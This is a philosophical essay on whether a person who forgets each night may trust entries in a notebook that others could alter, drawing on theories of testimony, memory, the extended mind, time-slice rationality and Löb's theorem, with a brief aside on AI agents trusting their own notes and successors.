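Perhaps people are honest because they pressure each other to be. Simion and Kelp discuss Graham's earlier proposal that people absorb a social norm of telling the truth and often follow it even when lying would benefit them. He supports it with the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, refuses, neither gets anything. If both were purely selfish, the proposer would offer almost nothing and the responder would accept. In many cultures, however, proposers offer about 40 per cent and responders tend to refuse much smaller shares. Simion and Kelp doubt that absorbed norms explain this, because people behave differently when more money is involved. In the highest-stakes condition of one experiment, only one of 24 responders refused.

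Graham also expects hearers to watch for signs of dishonesty. Simion and Kelp reply that people are too bad at detecting lies for this to help much. On their own account, norms work by changing people's incentives. A liar risks punishment and a bad reputation, so honesty is normally the sensible choice, and a speaker needs an unusually strong reason to be dishonest. Because speakers are honest by default, hearers may believe them by default, without evidence that speakers follow the norm. Similarly, a child may cross the road at a green light because drivers do stop, even if she has no idea why.

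This explanation fits a conversation better than a notebook, because it needs a teller whom other people can hold to the norm. A guest who leaves the traveller a signed note about well 3 would be embarrassed if she fell ill, but a guest who secretly changes a "2" to a "3" is under no such pressure. The traveller herself is a doubtful case, because nobody would punish her for a false line in her own notebook, although she has good reasons to be accurate. A norm that people have absorbed would fit a notebook better, because conscience can keep them honest when nobody is watching. But if Simion and Kelp are right about the ultimatum game, people may not follow such a norm when they have a lot to gain.

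They state their conclusion for hearers in general, so this limit comes from their reasoning, not from anything they say about notebooks. The two views still disagree about notes whose author is unknown. Burge's principle supports trusting an unsigned entry as much as a signed one, while an account based on social consequences strongly supports trusting the signed entry but gives much less support to one that anybody could have written.

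### Seeing the words, and words from machines

Burge originally made a bolder claim as well, that perception sometimes adds nothing to the support for a belief we get from other people. We have to see or hear the words, but only as a student might need a diagram to follow a proof in geometry. Once she understands the proof, the diagram no longer matters. If he was right, a belief based on someone's word could be a priori, meaning that its support doesn't come from the senses.

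Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, contrast the role of a diagram in a proof with the role of testimony. If the student learns that she hallucinated the diagram, her proof is as good as before. But if Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner, and Ben then gets evidence that he hallucinated the conversation, he loses his reason for believing the stop sign is there. They also compare hearing from Mary that it is three o'clock with reading the time from a clock. In both cases Ben perceives a conventional sign and forms his belief without conscious inference. If his belief is a priori when it comes from Mary, they ask why it shouldn't also be a priori when it comes from the clock.

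Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, replied that the entitlement rests on a conceptual connection between assertion, reason and truth. He excluded outputs that we are not entitled to understand as acts of assertion, or "as any other expression of reason". A clock seems to be a clear example, because it indicates the time without asserting anything. Burge can therefore treat Mary and the clock differently, but this doesn't answer the point about hallucination, because Ben still depends on having really heard her.

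Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, also argues that the support must be partly empirical. She takes Burge to assume that perception can entitle us only to beliefs about the things we perceive, and she objects that seeing a light on in a professor's office can support the belief that the professor is in. Graham denies that Burge relied on this assumption. Malmgren also argues that to know that someone said something, we must first know through perception that a particular person said it. Graham replies that we can know that somebody said it without knowing who. The traveller seems to be an example, since she can tell that someone wrote that the water is safe without knowing who. But she can tell this only by looking at the page, which supports Malmgren's conclusion that the support is partly empirical, even if Malmgren's argument for it fails.

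By 2011 Burge had accepted that the support always comes partly from perception, but he kept the Acceptance Principle, which Malmgren had deliberately left aside. So if the traveller learns that she read the entry in bad light, or that she often confuses 3 and 8 when reading, she has reason to doubt what she read, however honest the writer was.

Burge's remark about outputs matters more if a machine wrote the note. Suppose an automatic sensor prints "Well 3: safe" every hour. The sensor resembles the clock, so the principle would not cover its printout, and the traveller would need some other ground for relying on it. The people who built the sensor might have given her one, if they had in effect asserted that it prints "safe" only when the water is safe.

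A note written by an AI system is harder to classify. Burge's argument doesn't require a human source, so a note isn't excluded just because a machine wrote it. But the note must express reason, and on Burge's account that depends on whether the system has beliefs and acts for reasons, which his remark leaves open. If such notes don't count, an AI agent could not use the principle to trust its own notes, even if nobody had altered them. Graham's wording would still cover a reader who thought a person wrote the note, at least until she learned what had written it.

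### When other people can write in the notebook

Whether the traveller may believe her notes now depends on what counts as a stronger reason not to believe them. She knows that other people can write in her notebook. That might already be such a reason, or she might need to know that somebody has done so.

She might find the notebook one morning on the common table, where any guest could have opened it, but nothing suggests that anyone did. On another morning, a guest might tell her at breakfast that he saw a stranger writing in it during the night.

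A follower of Burge would say that only the second morning gives her a reason for doubt. Burge holds that we may rely on the conditions of a communication being normal unless we have reason to think they are not. Any speaker can lie, and if that ability counted as a reason for doubt, the principle would never permit anyone to believe what they are told. The ability to write in someone's notebook looks like the same kind of fact. People also believe road signs, library books and medicine labels without asking who has had access to them.

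The opposite answer is that those examples are safe because somebody would probably notice an error. Local drivers know the way, so they would notice a false road sign, and a pharmacist knows what should be on the label. Someone with an ordinary memory who kept a diary would often notice if "well 2" had become "well 3". Nobody would notice that change in the traveller's notebook, and she knows this, so even on the first morning she has a reason to think that conditions are not normal. It is also hard to extend the usual presumption of honesty to a person who secretly changes her notes, because even if he has the right well in mind, he is making his words look like hers.

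This second argument shows that tampering would be easy to get away with, but not that anyone would want to do it, and most guests presumably have no interest in what a stranger writes about wells. Simion and Kelp discuss a used-car salesman who says that a car is in mint condition. The buyer has no evidence that this salesman is lying, but Simion and Kelp treat his role as enough to create a defeater. A salesman is no more able to lie than anyone else, so his motive must make the difference.

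The keeper could also have a motive on the first morning if he charges guests for water from well 3. The traveller would then have a reason to doubt the entry that the water is safe, even if nobody has seen him near the notebook and she has no evidence that he wrote in it. She would have no such reason to doubt an entry that well 3 is foul, since he would hardly have written that.

The second morning is also less decisive than it looked. Suppose the guest adds that the stranger wrote only one line, and the notebook has 500 entries. If nothing singles out the entry about well 3, the chance that the stranger wrote it is 1 in 500. The traveller probably misreads her test strips more often than that. She may therefore have less reason to doubt the entry when she knows that someone has written in the notebook than when she knows that someone could have and would profit from it.

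Access alone therefore does not give the traveller a reason to doubt an entry, even when nobody would notice a change, but access combined with a motive can, even without evidence about that particular entry. Once she has such a reason, she can no longer believe the entry by default. Simion and Kelp add that general evidence of honesty may not be enough to restore trust, because a murder suspect who is usually truthful still has a reason to lie about the murder. The traveller would need something that removes this particular doubt, such as learning that the keeper has been away since before the date of the entry.

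Anti-reductionism therefore helps her most with entries that nobody has a reason to change. She may believe by default that the third stair creaks and that the bakery is opposite the church. But if she knows that the keeper sells water from well 3, she needs evidence before believing that the water is safe, as she would under reductionism.

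## The view that one's own notes deserve special trust

Reductionists and anti-reductionists would both have the traveller judge her own notes by the same rule as a stranger's. Yet most people who find a reminder in their own diary don't feel that they are taking anyone's word for it. Philosophers have offered three arguments that might justify this feeling: notes might preserve a justification as memory does, a notebook might be part of its owner's mind, or the trust we all have to place in our own faculties might extend to what we wrote with them.

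### What memory preserves

You probably know most of your colleagues' names without remembering how you learned them. You have lost your evidence that one colleague's name is Fred, but it would be strange to say you no longer have any right to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of forgotten evidence. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman answer that you still have other evidence, such as your general tendency to believe things for good reasons. A more popular answer is preservationism, the view that memory preserves a belief's original justification. If you had good reason to believe something when you learned it, and have kept the belief in memory ever since, you are still justified unless you have acquired a reason to doubt it (a defeater).

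Like Fred, the traveller has lost her evidence. Yesterday she saw the test strip change colour, and today she has only the result. If Fred's loss does no harm, perhaps hers doesn't either. Burge's account of memory makes the comparison attractive. Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, quotes Burge's claim that reasoning presupposes that we can reuse an earlier step "with unchanged warrant", meaning with as much right to it as we had at first. When adding up a long sum, some people keep the carried numbers in their heads and others write them in the margin. It would be odd if only the first group had a right to trust the total.

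If a notebook preserves the justification its writer had, it also preserves any lack of justification. Suppose the traveller tested well 3 carefully but ran out of strips and guessed about well 5, and both entries read, "The water is safe." On this view, she may believe the entry about well 3 but not the one about well 5, although she can see no difference between them. David James Barnett uses a similar case, reported in *Preserving Reasons* (Longworth 2021), to argue that a speaker's reasons cannot justify a hearer who does not have them. The reliable Sherlock tells you one thing, the unreliable Clouseau tells you another, and you have no evidence about which is the better source. Barnett thinks it would be "flagrantly irrational" to believe only Sherlock. By the same reasoning, the traveller should treat her two entries alike, even though she tested only well 3.

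A preservationist can reply that memory has the same problem, since a careful belief and a careless one may feel identical years later. But memory depends on a continuity that notes lack. Longworth compares remembering to a pair of curtains staying scarlet. The curtains cannot pass their particular scarlet on to another pair, or keep it through a period of being vanilla. He treats a message left for oneself as testimony within one person's life, because the person loses the belief, or the reasons for it, before reading the message. The traveller loses both overnight, so each morning she needs reasons to form the belief again.

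Even if accepting the entry gives the traveller back yesterday's reasons, she has to decide whether to accept it, and how firmly, before she has them. If she believes it only as firmly as this morning's reasons allow, yesterday's reasons make no difference. If she believes it more firmly, she is relying on reasons she didn't have when she decided. Longworth suspects that this argument is too demanding, because some reasons may become available only when a person comes to know what they support. He therefore finds it plausible that testimony can pass on reasons. But his defence applies to testimony in general. If a note can pass its writer's reasons to its reader, the traveller could get them from a competent guest's note just as well as from her own.

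Matthen doubts that even memory simply preserves beliefs. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at a restaurant called Lumière. When a friend told him the restaurant now listed somebody else, he forgot nothing, but he came to believe that Feenie used to be the chef. Matthen concludes that memory keeps a trace, and that the mind constructs a belief from it using whatever else it knows. Remembered images also show signs of construction. Freud described a childhood memory of a meadow in which he could see himself playing, a view he can never have had.

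Matthen agrees with Burge that we may use what we remember without first establishing that memory is reliable. But he denies that the original justification survives intact, because a belief about the present also needs the premise that nothing has changed. He used to believe that the capital of the Federal Republic of Germany was Bonn and that a pound was worth 2.2 Canadian dollars, and his reasons then are not enough to justify believing either now. "The water is safe" is the same sort of claim. Even if the traveller wrote it after a perfect test, the test justified only a belief about the water on that day.

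A notebook goes out of date more easily than memory because its wording is fixed. Matthen's belief changed to the past tense as soon as he heard about the new chef. If the traveller hears at breakfast that a goat has fallen into well 3, her notebook will still read "The water is safe" the next morning unless she changes it. She also has trouble working out how old an entry is. Matthen can date an Iranian election by recalling that he read about it while thinking about his 2006 move to Toronto. The traveller has no such memories, so an undated entry could be from last week or last year.

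### Otto's notebook

The traveller would have kept her belief about well 3 overnight if the belief had been stored in her notebook. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that beliefs can exist outside the head in this way. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. We would ordinarily say that she believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

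Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. One objection is that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the address by reading it. They reply that nobody describes Inga as believing only that the address was in her memory. Otto uses the notebook so habitually that the extra step does not help explain what he does. They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin in but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so they say he believes the museum is there, although he and Otto differ only in what their notebooks contain.

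If the traveller is like Otto, reading the entry is a way of remembering, and her belief lasted through the night. Under preservationism, it could then keep yesterday's justification. She needs preservationism as well as the claim about Otto, because that claim concerns only what he believes, not whether he is justified. Twin Otto's mistake also counts as his belief, but writing it down did not give him a good reason for it.

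Clark and Chalmers name four features that make the notebook a clear case of stored belief.

| Feature | Otto | The traveller and the entry about well 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. | She has this if she looks up a well every time before drinking. |
| Ready access | He carries the notebook everywhere. | She leaves it on the common table but can usually fetch it. |
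| Automatic endorsement | He accepts what he finds without questioning it. | She is wondering whether to believe it. |
| Past endorsement | He once consciously accepted the information, and it is there because he did. | She doesn't know whether she ever accepted it. |

The traveller could easily use the notebook constantly and keep it within reach. Short interruptions wouldn't matter, since Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep any more than Otto can read his notebook in the shower. The requirement that she endorse the entries automatically is harder to meet. If she read the entry and went straight off to fill her bottle, she would be like Otto, but once she asks whether she may believe it, she is no longer endorsing it automatically. The argument therefore works only for people who haven't asked whether to trust their notes, so it is little help to someone who wants an answer.

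An agent that cannot confirm it wrote a note does not know whether it endorsed the note's content in the past. The traveller endorsed the entry if she tested well 3, accepted the result and wrote it down, but not if the keeper changed a "2" to a "3", because then she never accepted that well 3 was safe. So she would have to find out who wrote the entry before she could tell whether it was part of her mind.

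Clark and Chalmers are not sure that past endorsement is necessary. They suggest that people might acquire beliefs they never consciously accepted, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They also ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had put in his notebook, but don't give a firm answer. When Clark restated the conditions in *Memento's Revenge*, he listed only the other three.

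If past endorsement weren't required, an entry could count as the traveller's own belief whoever wrote it, as long as she used it the way Otto uses his notebook. A forger could then give her a belief by writing a line in her book, just as an implanted false memory gives someone a false belief, and her already believing it would be no sign that it was true. So the traveller can't tell whether the argument applies to her entry if past endorsement is required, and without that requirement the argument applies to forgeries as well.

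### Guarding a shared notebook

Clark and Chalmers anticipated the worry that someone might interfere with Otto's notebook. They answered that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility doesn't mean she has no beliefs. Kim Sterelny raised the stronger objection that interference is a normal hazard outside the body. According to Clark, Sterelny (2004) argues in *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind* that tools such as diaries and compasses operate in a "common and often contested" space. The parts of one body have evolved to cooperate, so the signals between them need little checking. But perception has to deal with other creatures that hide, mimic and mislead, so a sensible animal is careful about what it seems to see. Sterelny concludes that there is a real boundary between a mind and the tools it uses.

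Parsell (2005), in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment*, explains that Otto has to check his notebook to keep it reliable, but if he checks it, he no longer endorses its contents automatically.

Clark replies that we often don't check what we perceive. In experiments on change blindness, people watching a film clip fail to notice large alterations to the scene while attending to something else. He thinks this happens because the brain relies on the scene staying the same and uses it in place of a stored memory. Such tricks are normally too rare to be worth guarding against. Otto treats his notebook the same way. Clark accepts that if someone started to alter the notebook, and Otto noticed and became cautious, it would stop being part of his mind. But he suggests that if Otto doesn't worry about people forging entries in his handwriting, perhaps "the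 channel is as secure as it needs to be".

This reply works best for people who can learn from being tricked. If a friend writes a false appointment in your diary as a joke, you will probably guard the diary more carefully afterwards, so your caution reflects, at least roughly, how often people have deceived you. The traveller forgets every trick by the next morning. She would feel as relaxed in a guesthouse full of forgers as in an honest one, so she cannot use that feeling to judge which kind she is in. She could write herself a warning, but a forger could remove it.

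Parsell thinks some safeguards might not need attention. The brain might detect deception as a by-product of how its networks work, or people might rely on something in their surroundings to protect them. The sealed strongbox would be an example of the second type, but the origin of an entry kept there is confirmed, so the traveller's problem doesn't arise.

Sterelny later allowed that the extended mind picture is "not false", and now treats cases like Otto's as an extreme form of the much more common practice of using the environment to support thinking. A notebook that one person always carries and nobody else touches is close to this extreme. The traveller's notebook is further from it, because she leaves it where any guest can pick it up.

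### Trust in one's own faculties

The philosopher Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), offers an argument that doesn't require the notebook to be part of anyone's mind. If you doubt your eyesight, an optician can test it, but you will have to read or hear the result, remember it and reason about what it means. Anyone who tries to show that their faculties as a whole are reliable must use those same faculties, so Foley concludes that nobody can have a guarantee that isn't circular. He thinks we can reasonably trust ourselves anyway, though this involves something like a leap of faith. The trust has limits, because our opinions still have to survive our own critical reflection, and we may find evidence that we are unreliable about certain things.

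Foley then argues that people who trust themselves should also, to some extent, trust others. Other people have shaped most of your opinions, and their faculties and surroundings are broadly similar to yours. If they were generally unreliable, you probably would be too. So it would be inconsistent to trust yourself but give their opinions no weight. This presumption of trust no longer holds if you have reason to think a particular person is unreliable. It also no longer holds if you already have a conflicting opinion, unless you have a special reason to think the other person is better placed to judge.

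Foley extends the argument to a person's past opinions. Your present opinions grew out of earlier ones, which you formed with much the same faculties, so if you trust the present ones, you should presume that the earlier ones were reasonable too. This seems right for the traveller. She trusts her eyes when she reads a test strip this morning, and she had the same eyes, training and kit yesterday, so it would be arbitrary to dismiss yesterday's reading only because it is older. She also has no present opinion about well 3 that could conflict with the entry. If she knows she wrote the entry, Foley's argument gives her some reason to believe it.

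But the argument also gives the traveller a reason to believe a guest's note. It extends trust in one's present self to anyone similar enough, and yesterday's self is just a very similar person. Foley gives priority to one's own opinions, but only to present ones. The traveller's present opinions could override what she thought yesterday, just as they could override what a guest thinks.

Perhaps her own notes are special because she cannot avoid relying on herself. She certainly can't think without the faculties she is using now, but it is less clear that she has to rely on the notebook, because she could ignore it and test the well again. However, she also relies on memory within a single day, since she has to remember which well the water came from until the strip changes colour. If she may trust her memory for six hours because she couldn't complete a test otherwise, it seems she may trust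 her notes for two weeks because she couldn't compare twelve wells otherwise. Her need is similar in both cases, but the keeper can tamper with her notebook much more easily than with her memory of this morning.

The traveller knows more about her own skill and motives than about the guests', so she has good reason to trust her own notes more than a stranger's. But this knowledge is the kind of evidence about a source that Fricker asks for, and the traveller might have equally good evidence about her sister. Barnett, who argues that a diary has no special authority over its author, could accept all of this.

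She also cannot be completely sure that her earlier self meant to help her. Clark took his title from the film *Memento*, whose hero, Leonard, cannot form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. At one point Leonard deliberately leaves himself a misleading clue so that he will later hunt down a man he has chosen.

These reasons for favouring her own notes apply only to the extent that the traveller has reason to think she wrote the entry. That depends partly on how well people recognise their own words, which psychologists have tested. Foley's general presumption depends less on authorship, because it covers the guests too. It therefore helps her with an unconfirmed entry in much the same way as anti-reductionism does, and it also fails when she has reason to suspect the keeper.

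### Proofs recorded in the store

Knowing who wrote an entry doesn't always settle whether to accept it, even when the author reasons perfectly. Suppose a mathematician loses his memory every night and accepts a mathematical statement only if he can prove it. In a sealed strongbox he finds a note in his own handwriting that reads "I proved P" but doesn't include the proof. To conclude P from the note, he needs the rule that whatever he has proved is true.

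Suppose that all his proofs use a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. If T is strong enough for arithmetic, it can express the claim "T proves P" as a statement about numbers. Logicians write this claim as □P. The rule he needs is then □P → P, for every statement P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about when such a system can prove an instance of this rule:

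**If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.**

One way to prove this uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □P → P but does not prove P. We can then add "P is false" to T as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that P is false, so by □P → P it also proves that T does not prove P. But if T does not prove P, the enlarged system is consistent, so it has proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

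If T could prove the rule for every statement, it would also prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the rule in general. The rule still holds if T's axioms are true and its rules of inference are sound, because everything T proves is then true.

So even if the mathematician assumes his note is accurate, T does not in general allow him to conclude that P is true. If the store contains the whole proof, he can work through it again and derive P without using the rule. Otherwise he could add the rule for T as a set of new axioms, giving him a stronger system in which he can rely on T's results. But the stronger system can't prove the corresponding rule about itself. If he uses it to prove something today and keeps only a note of the result, he will need a still stronger system to rely on that note tomorrow.

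Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discuss a similar problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an AI agent that acts only on what it can prove and must decide whether to build a successor that works the same way. The agent needs to trust proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. In the simplest design, it can do this only if the successor's proof system is weaker than its own, so each generation can prove less than the last.

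A resetting agent would face this problem with both its past and its future work. To accept yesterday's results without rechecking them, it needs a stronger system than it had yesterday. But to approve in advance whatever it will do tomorrow on the basis of new proofs, it needs a stronger system than it will have tomorrow, so it cannot do both every day.

The difficulty is smaller for an agent that needs only probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that learns to trust its own later judgements. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. The traveller also needs only probability, since the test strip only made it probable that the water in well 3 was safe. Löb's theorem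 doesn't limit how confident she may be that she read the strip correctly.

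## The view that a past self is one more witness

If the traveller favours her own notes because of facts about their writer, and she could know the same kind of facts about her sister, perhaps she should treat her past self like any other witness. She would then ask whether her past self was able to find out about well 3 and had any reason to mislead her.

### The detective and his diary

In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett describes a detective who examines his clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later the detective reports this to the chief of police without going over the clues in his mind. In a sequel set years afterwards, he has forgotten both the conclusion and the clues, but he finds his lost diary and reads in it that Plum did it.

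When the detective talks to the chief, the justification for the detective's belief still depends on how good the clues were. The chief has never seen the clues, so the justification for his belief depends on his reasons for thinking the detective reliable. Barnett puts the detective of the sequel in the chief's position. The detective now has only a sentence in a diary and whatever he knows about the man who wrote it, and the chief would have had the same if he had found the diary first.

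This view rests on what Barnett calls the naive theory of testimony. On this theory, when somebody tells you something, you first learn only that she said it, and you need grounds for taking this as a sign that it is true. Barnett doesn't say whether the grounds must be evidence about the speaker, as reductionists require, or could be a default entitlement to think that one's sources are reliable, so his view is compatible with reductionism and with at least some forms of anti-reductionism. On his view, the traveller should judge her own notes by the standard she applies to other people's, but she still has to decide what that standard should be.

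### Two entries that look alike

Barnett argues against what he calls the responsibility account, a view he has often met in conversation. It holds that you are not to blame for a stranger's bad reasoning if you believe him, but that you alone are to blame if you reasoned badly yourself, wrote down the result and believed it again on reading it. On this account, how much credit your own note deserves depends on how well you did the work behind it.

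To test this, Barnett imagines that years ago you believed one thing for good reasons and another for bad reasons. You wrote both in your diary, along with the reasons, and then forgot everything. Today you read the two conclusions but not the reasons. The traveller's tested entry about well 3 and her guess about well 5 are such a pair, because they are worded alike. Barnett's argument has the same form as the one about Sherlock and Clouseau, and applied to her entries it goes like this:

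1. Suppose that she ought to believe the entry about well 3 and ought not to believe the entry about well 5.
2. Anyone who considers a claim either believes it or withholds belief, so she ought to withhold belief about well 5.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. So she ought to believe the entry about well 3 while withholding belief about well 5.
4. But she is aware of nothing that favours one entry over the other. Treating them differently would be irrational, and nobody ought to be irrational.
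5. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

One could resist this argument by saying that a justified belief is only permitted, not required, and that permissions don't always combine. Given an unclear forecast, you might be free to believe that it will rain or to withhold belief, and equally free about whether it will be cloudy, but you could not sensibly believe that it will rain while withholding belief about whether it will be cloudy. Barnett answers that this objection requires both attitudes to be permitted in each case. On the responsibility account, withholding belief is the only justified attitude to the entry about well 5.

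A more radical reply separates being justified from being rational by one's own lights. Few philosophers go that far. Even those who let justification depend on facts the believer can't know usually add that she loses it if she has strong reasons for doubt. Barnett points out that this condition applies to beliefs one at a time, so it wouldn't rule out a traveller trusting one of two identical entries and not the other. A philosopher who separated justification from rationality entirely could still say that the entry about well 3 has something good about it. That is true, and it may affect what the traveller knows. Barnett accepts that a reader doesn't normally gain knowledge from a writer who had no good reason for what he wrote. But it wouldn't help her decide which entry to believe.

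The argument rules out only credit that varies with the hidden quality of the work. Someone could propose a fixed bonus for everything the traveller wrote herself, good or bad. She would then treat the two entries alike, so step 4 would not apply. The comparison with the chief is the better objection to a fixed bonus. If he and the detective know exactly the same facts about the diary's author, it is hard to see why the detective should be more confident merely because he wrote it. In any case, the traveller could give the bonus only to entries she had reason to think were hers.

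The traveller can sometimes break the tie by turning the page. She might find "three strips, all clear" under one conclusion and "out of strips, but it looks clean" under the other. She can't remember writing these lines either, but if she trusts the notebook at all, they give her a reason to prefer the first conclusion. They don't help until she reads them, because on Barnett's view a belief depends on reasons the believer has, not on reasons she could easily get.

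### Why remembering is different

Barnett resists the natural conclusion that memory is a kind of testimony too. He describes a case in which you form one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. By Wednesday you have forgotten nothing, though you aren't thinking about your reasons for either. We can say that only the first belief is justified, because you still remember your bad reasons for the second and could see through them, which the reader of the two diary entries cannot do.

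To explain this, he proposes that reasons justify a belief only if the person actually holds the belief for those reasons. You believe that your friend is called Anna even when you aren't thinking about her. At those times you have no feeling of remembering her name, so such a feeling can't be your reason for the belief. It would be odd if your reason changed whenever her name crossed your mind. Likewise, when the detective talks to the chief, the clues are still the detective's reason for believing that Plum did it.

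By the time he finds the diary, he no longer believes what he wrote in it. Reading the entry gives him a new belief, and his reason for holding it is the entry. The clues helped cause this belief, since he would never have written the entry without them. But they also helped cause the chief's belief, and nobody would call them the chief's reasons.

The traveller goes through both stages every day. If she tests well 3 at noon, her belief at six that the water is safe still rests on the colour of the strip. The next morning, if she still believes it, her belief rests on a sentence in a notebook.

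Barnett concedes that the rules for memory would apply to a notebook if it really were part of its owner's mind, as some people say Otto's is. Otto's reason for believing that the museum is on 53rd Street would then be that somebody he trusts told him so. His reason could not be that the notebook says so, because he is supposed to have the belief before he looks. Barnett doubts that a notebook is ever part of someone's mind in this way, but he accepts that the rules for belief should follow the facts about the mind. The concession doesn't help a traveller who is wondering whether somebody else wrote her entry, because she isn't using the notebook as Otto does.

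### One person at two times

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden goes further than Barnett and denies that anyone's past self has special authority over them, with or without a diary. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. Hedden claims that, for purposes of rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as time-slices of two different people.

Hedden knows that treating a past self as one more witness sounds wrong. In his example, Frank, a physicist, favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a hall full of physicists who disagree about the same three interpretations may be reasonable. This seems to suggest that we should agree with our past selves in a way that we needn't agree with other people. Hedden explains that the physicists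 have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence throughout. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they ought to agree as well.

The view consists of two claims. Synchronicity is the claim that what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believed at other times. Impartiality is the claim that your opinions about what you believed at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your opinions about what other people believe. Impartiality matters more for the notebook. Under it, the traveller can learn from an entry, but she has no extra reason to believe it just because she wrote it.

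One of Hedden's two motives comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one puzzle, a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and makes two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman. But if the copy in Los Angeles wants to know what to believe about quantum mechanics, she can consider her evidence without resolving that dispute.

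The other motive is a mild internalism, the view that what you ought to believe depends on your own perspective. Hedden argues that your perspective consists of your present mental state, so a past that has left no trace there can't affect what you ought to believe. He uses a story by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether you will travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, they will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way, you are sure of your route. Once you arrive, you would remember mountains whichever way you had come, so your confidence that you came by the mountains should fall to one half.

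This conflicts with the standard rule for changing credences, which philosophers call conditionalization. According to that rule, when you learn E, your new credence in any claim H should equal your old credence in H given E:

**P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)**

You learn nothing relevant on reaching Shangri-La, so the rule would keep you certain that you came by the mountains. Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. If you are sure today that you had cereal for breakfast, the rule would keep you sure of it for life, even though you will have forgotten it in ten years.

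Hedden replaces it with a rule that mentions only the present. He assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, which he calls Uniqueness, and holds that you should always have the credences that your present total evidence supports. Uniqueness is controversial, but he needs something like it to explain what is wrong with Frank, and he would also need it for the traveller. Suppose she reads the same page every morning and finds it convincing on Tuesday, doubtful on Wednesday and convincing again on Thursday. She can't remember her earlier verdicts, so she can't try to be consistent with them. If Uniqueness is true and nothing else in her evidence changed, she got it wrong on at least one of those days.

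### Deferring to someone who saw the strip

People rely on their earlier opinions, and Hedden explains this with a rule about experts. He defines an expert as anyone you believe to have strictly more evidence than you and to assess it rationally. If you learn that an expert's credence in a claim is n, yours should be n too. A weather forecaster may count as an expert, and so may your earlier self. If you know that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you ought to believe now that you were eating it then.

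Yesterday's traveller saw the strip change colour, and today's traveller did not. That is a reason to defer to her, but it would be an equally good reason to defer to a guest who had done the same test. The rule is also limited, because Hedden's definition, taken literally, doesn't count yesterday's traveller as an expert if today's traveller has any evidence that she lacked. Trivial new evidence, such as what the keeper served for breakfast, presumably makes no difference. But if today's traveller hears that a goat has fallen into the well, it makes no sense for her to defer to her earlier self, who didn't know that.

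Facts about who wrote what can still be evidence. Suppose the traveller reads on two pages of the notebook that well 3 is safe. If she learns that she wrote both after a single test, the second page adds almost no evidence because the two reports have a common source. The effect would be the same if a guest had copied the second page from the first. Hedden discusses a similar case with two speakers and argues that identity isn't what weakens the evidence.

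*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* accepts the motives for Hedden's view but finds a problem with his rule. Suppose a claim seems true to you, and a moment later it seems false while you still remember how it seemed before. Your total evidence then appears to contain both the claim and its denial, and nobody can update on a contradiction. On Barnett's naive theory, the traveller avoids this problem when the notebook describes the water in well 3 as clear and she sees that it is cloudy. She learns from the page only that somebody wrote that the water was clear, which is consistent with what she sees.

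The same paper discusses an alternative rule by Christopher Meacham. You consider which credences you may have had before, work out what each would imply now, and average the results, weighting each by how likely you think it is that you had those credences. If the traveller thinks it 80 per cent likely that she was 95 per cent confident in the water yesterday, and 20 per cent likely that she was only 50 per cent confident, and she has learned nothing relevant since, she should now be 86 per cent confident. Like Hedden's, this rule depends only on her present opinions. But it covers only her own earlier credences, so it gives no guidance on an entry written by a guest. Impartiality would require a similar rule for the guest's credences.

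### Whose "I" it is

Some beliefs should change simply because time has passed. If you believe at noon that it is noon, you shouldn't still believe it at six. In *Updating as Communication* (2012), the philosopher Sarah Moss compares updating such beliefs to a conversation. When a friend phones from another city and says "It's raining here," you conclude that it is raining in her city and fit that into your own picture of the world. Moss likewise divides updating into two steps. You first use what you recall from your earlier self to form a provisional set of credences, and then adjust them for what you have learned since.

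Unlike most of us, the traveller receives a message from her earlier self, and she can't recall anything beyond it. To use the entry about well 3, she first has to remove the words whose meaning depends on the occasion, which leaves a claim about whoever wrote the line. She then has to work out her relation to the writer. If she wrote it yesterday, she can conclude that she tested the well yesterday. Finally, she adds anything she has learned since, such as the news about the goat.

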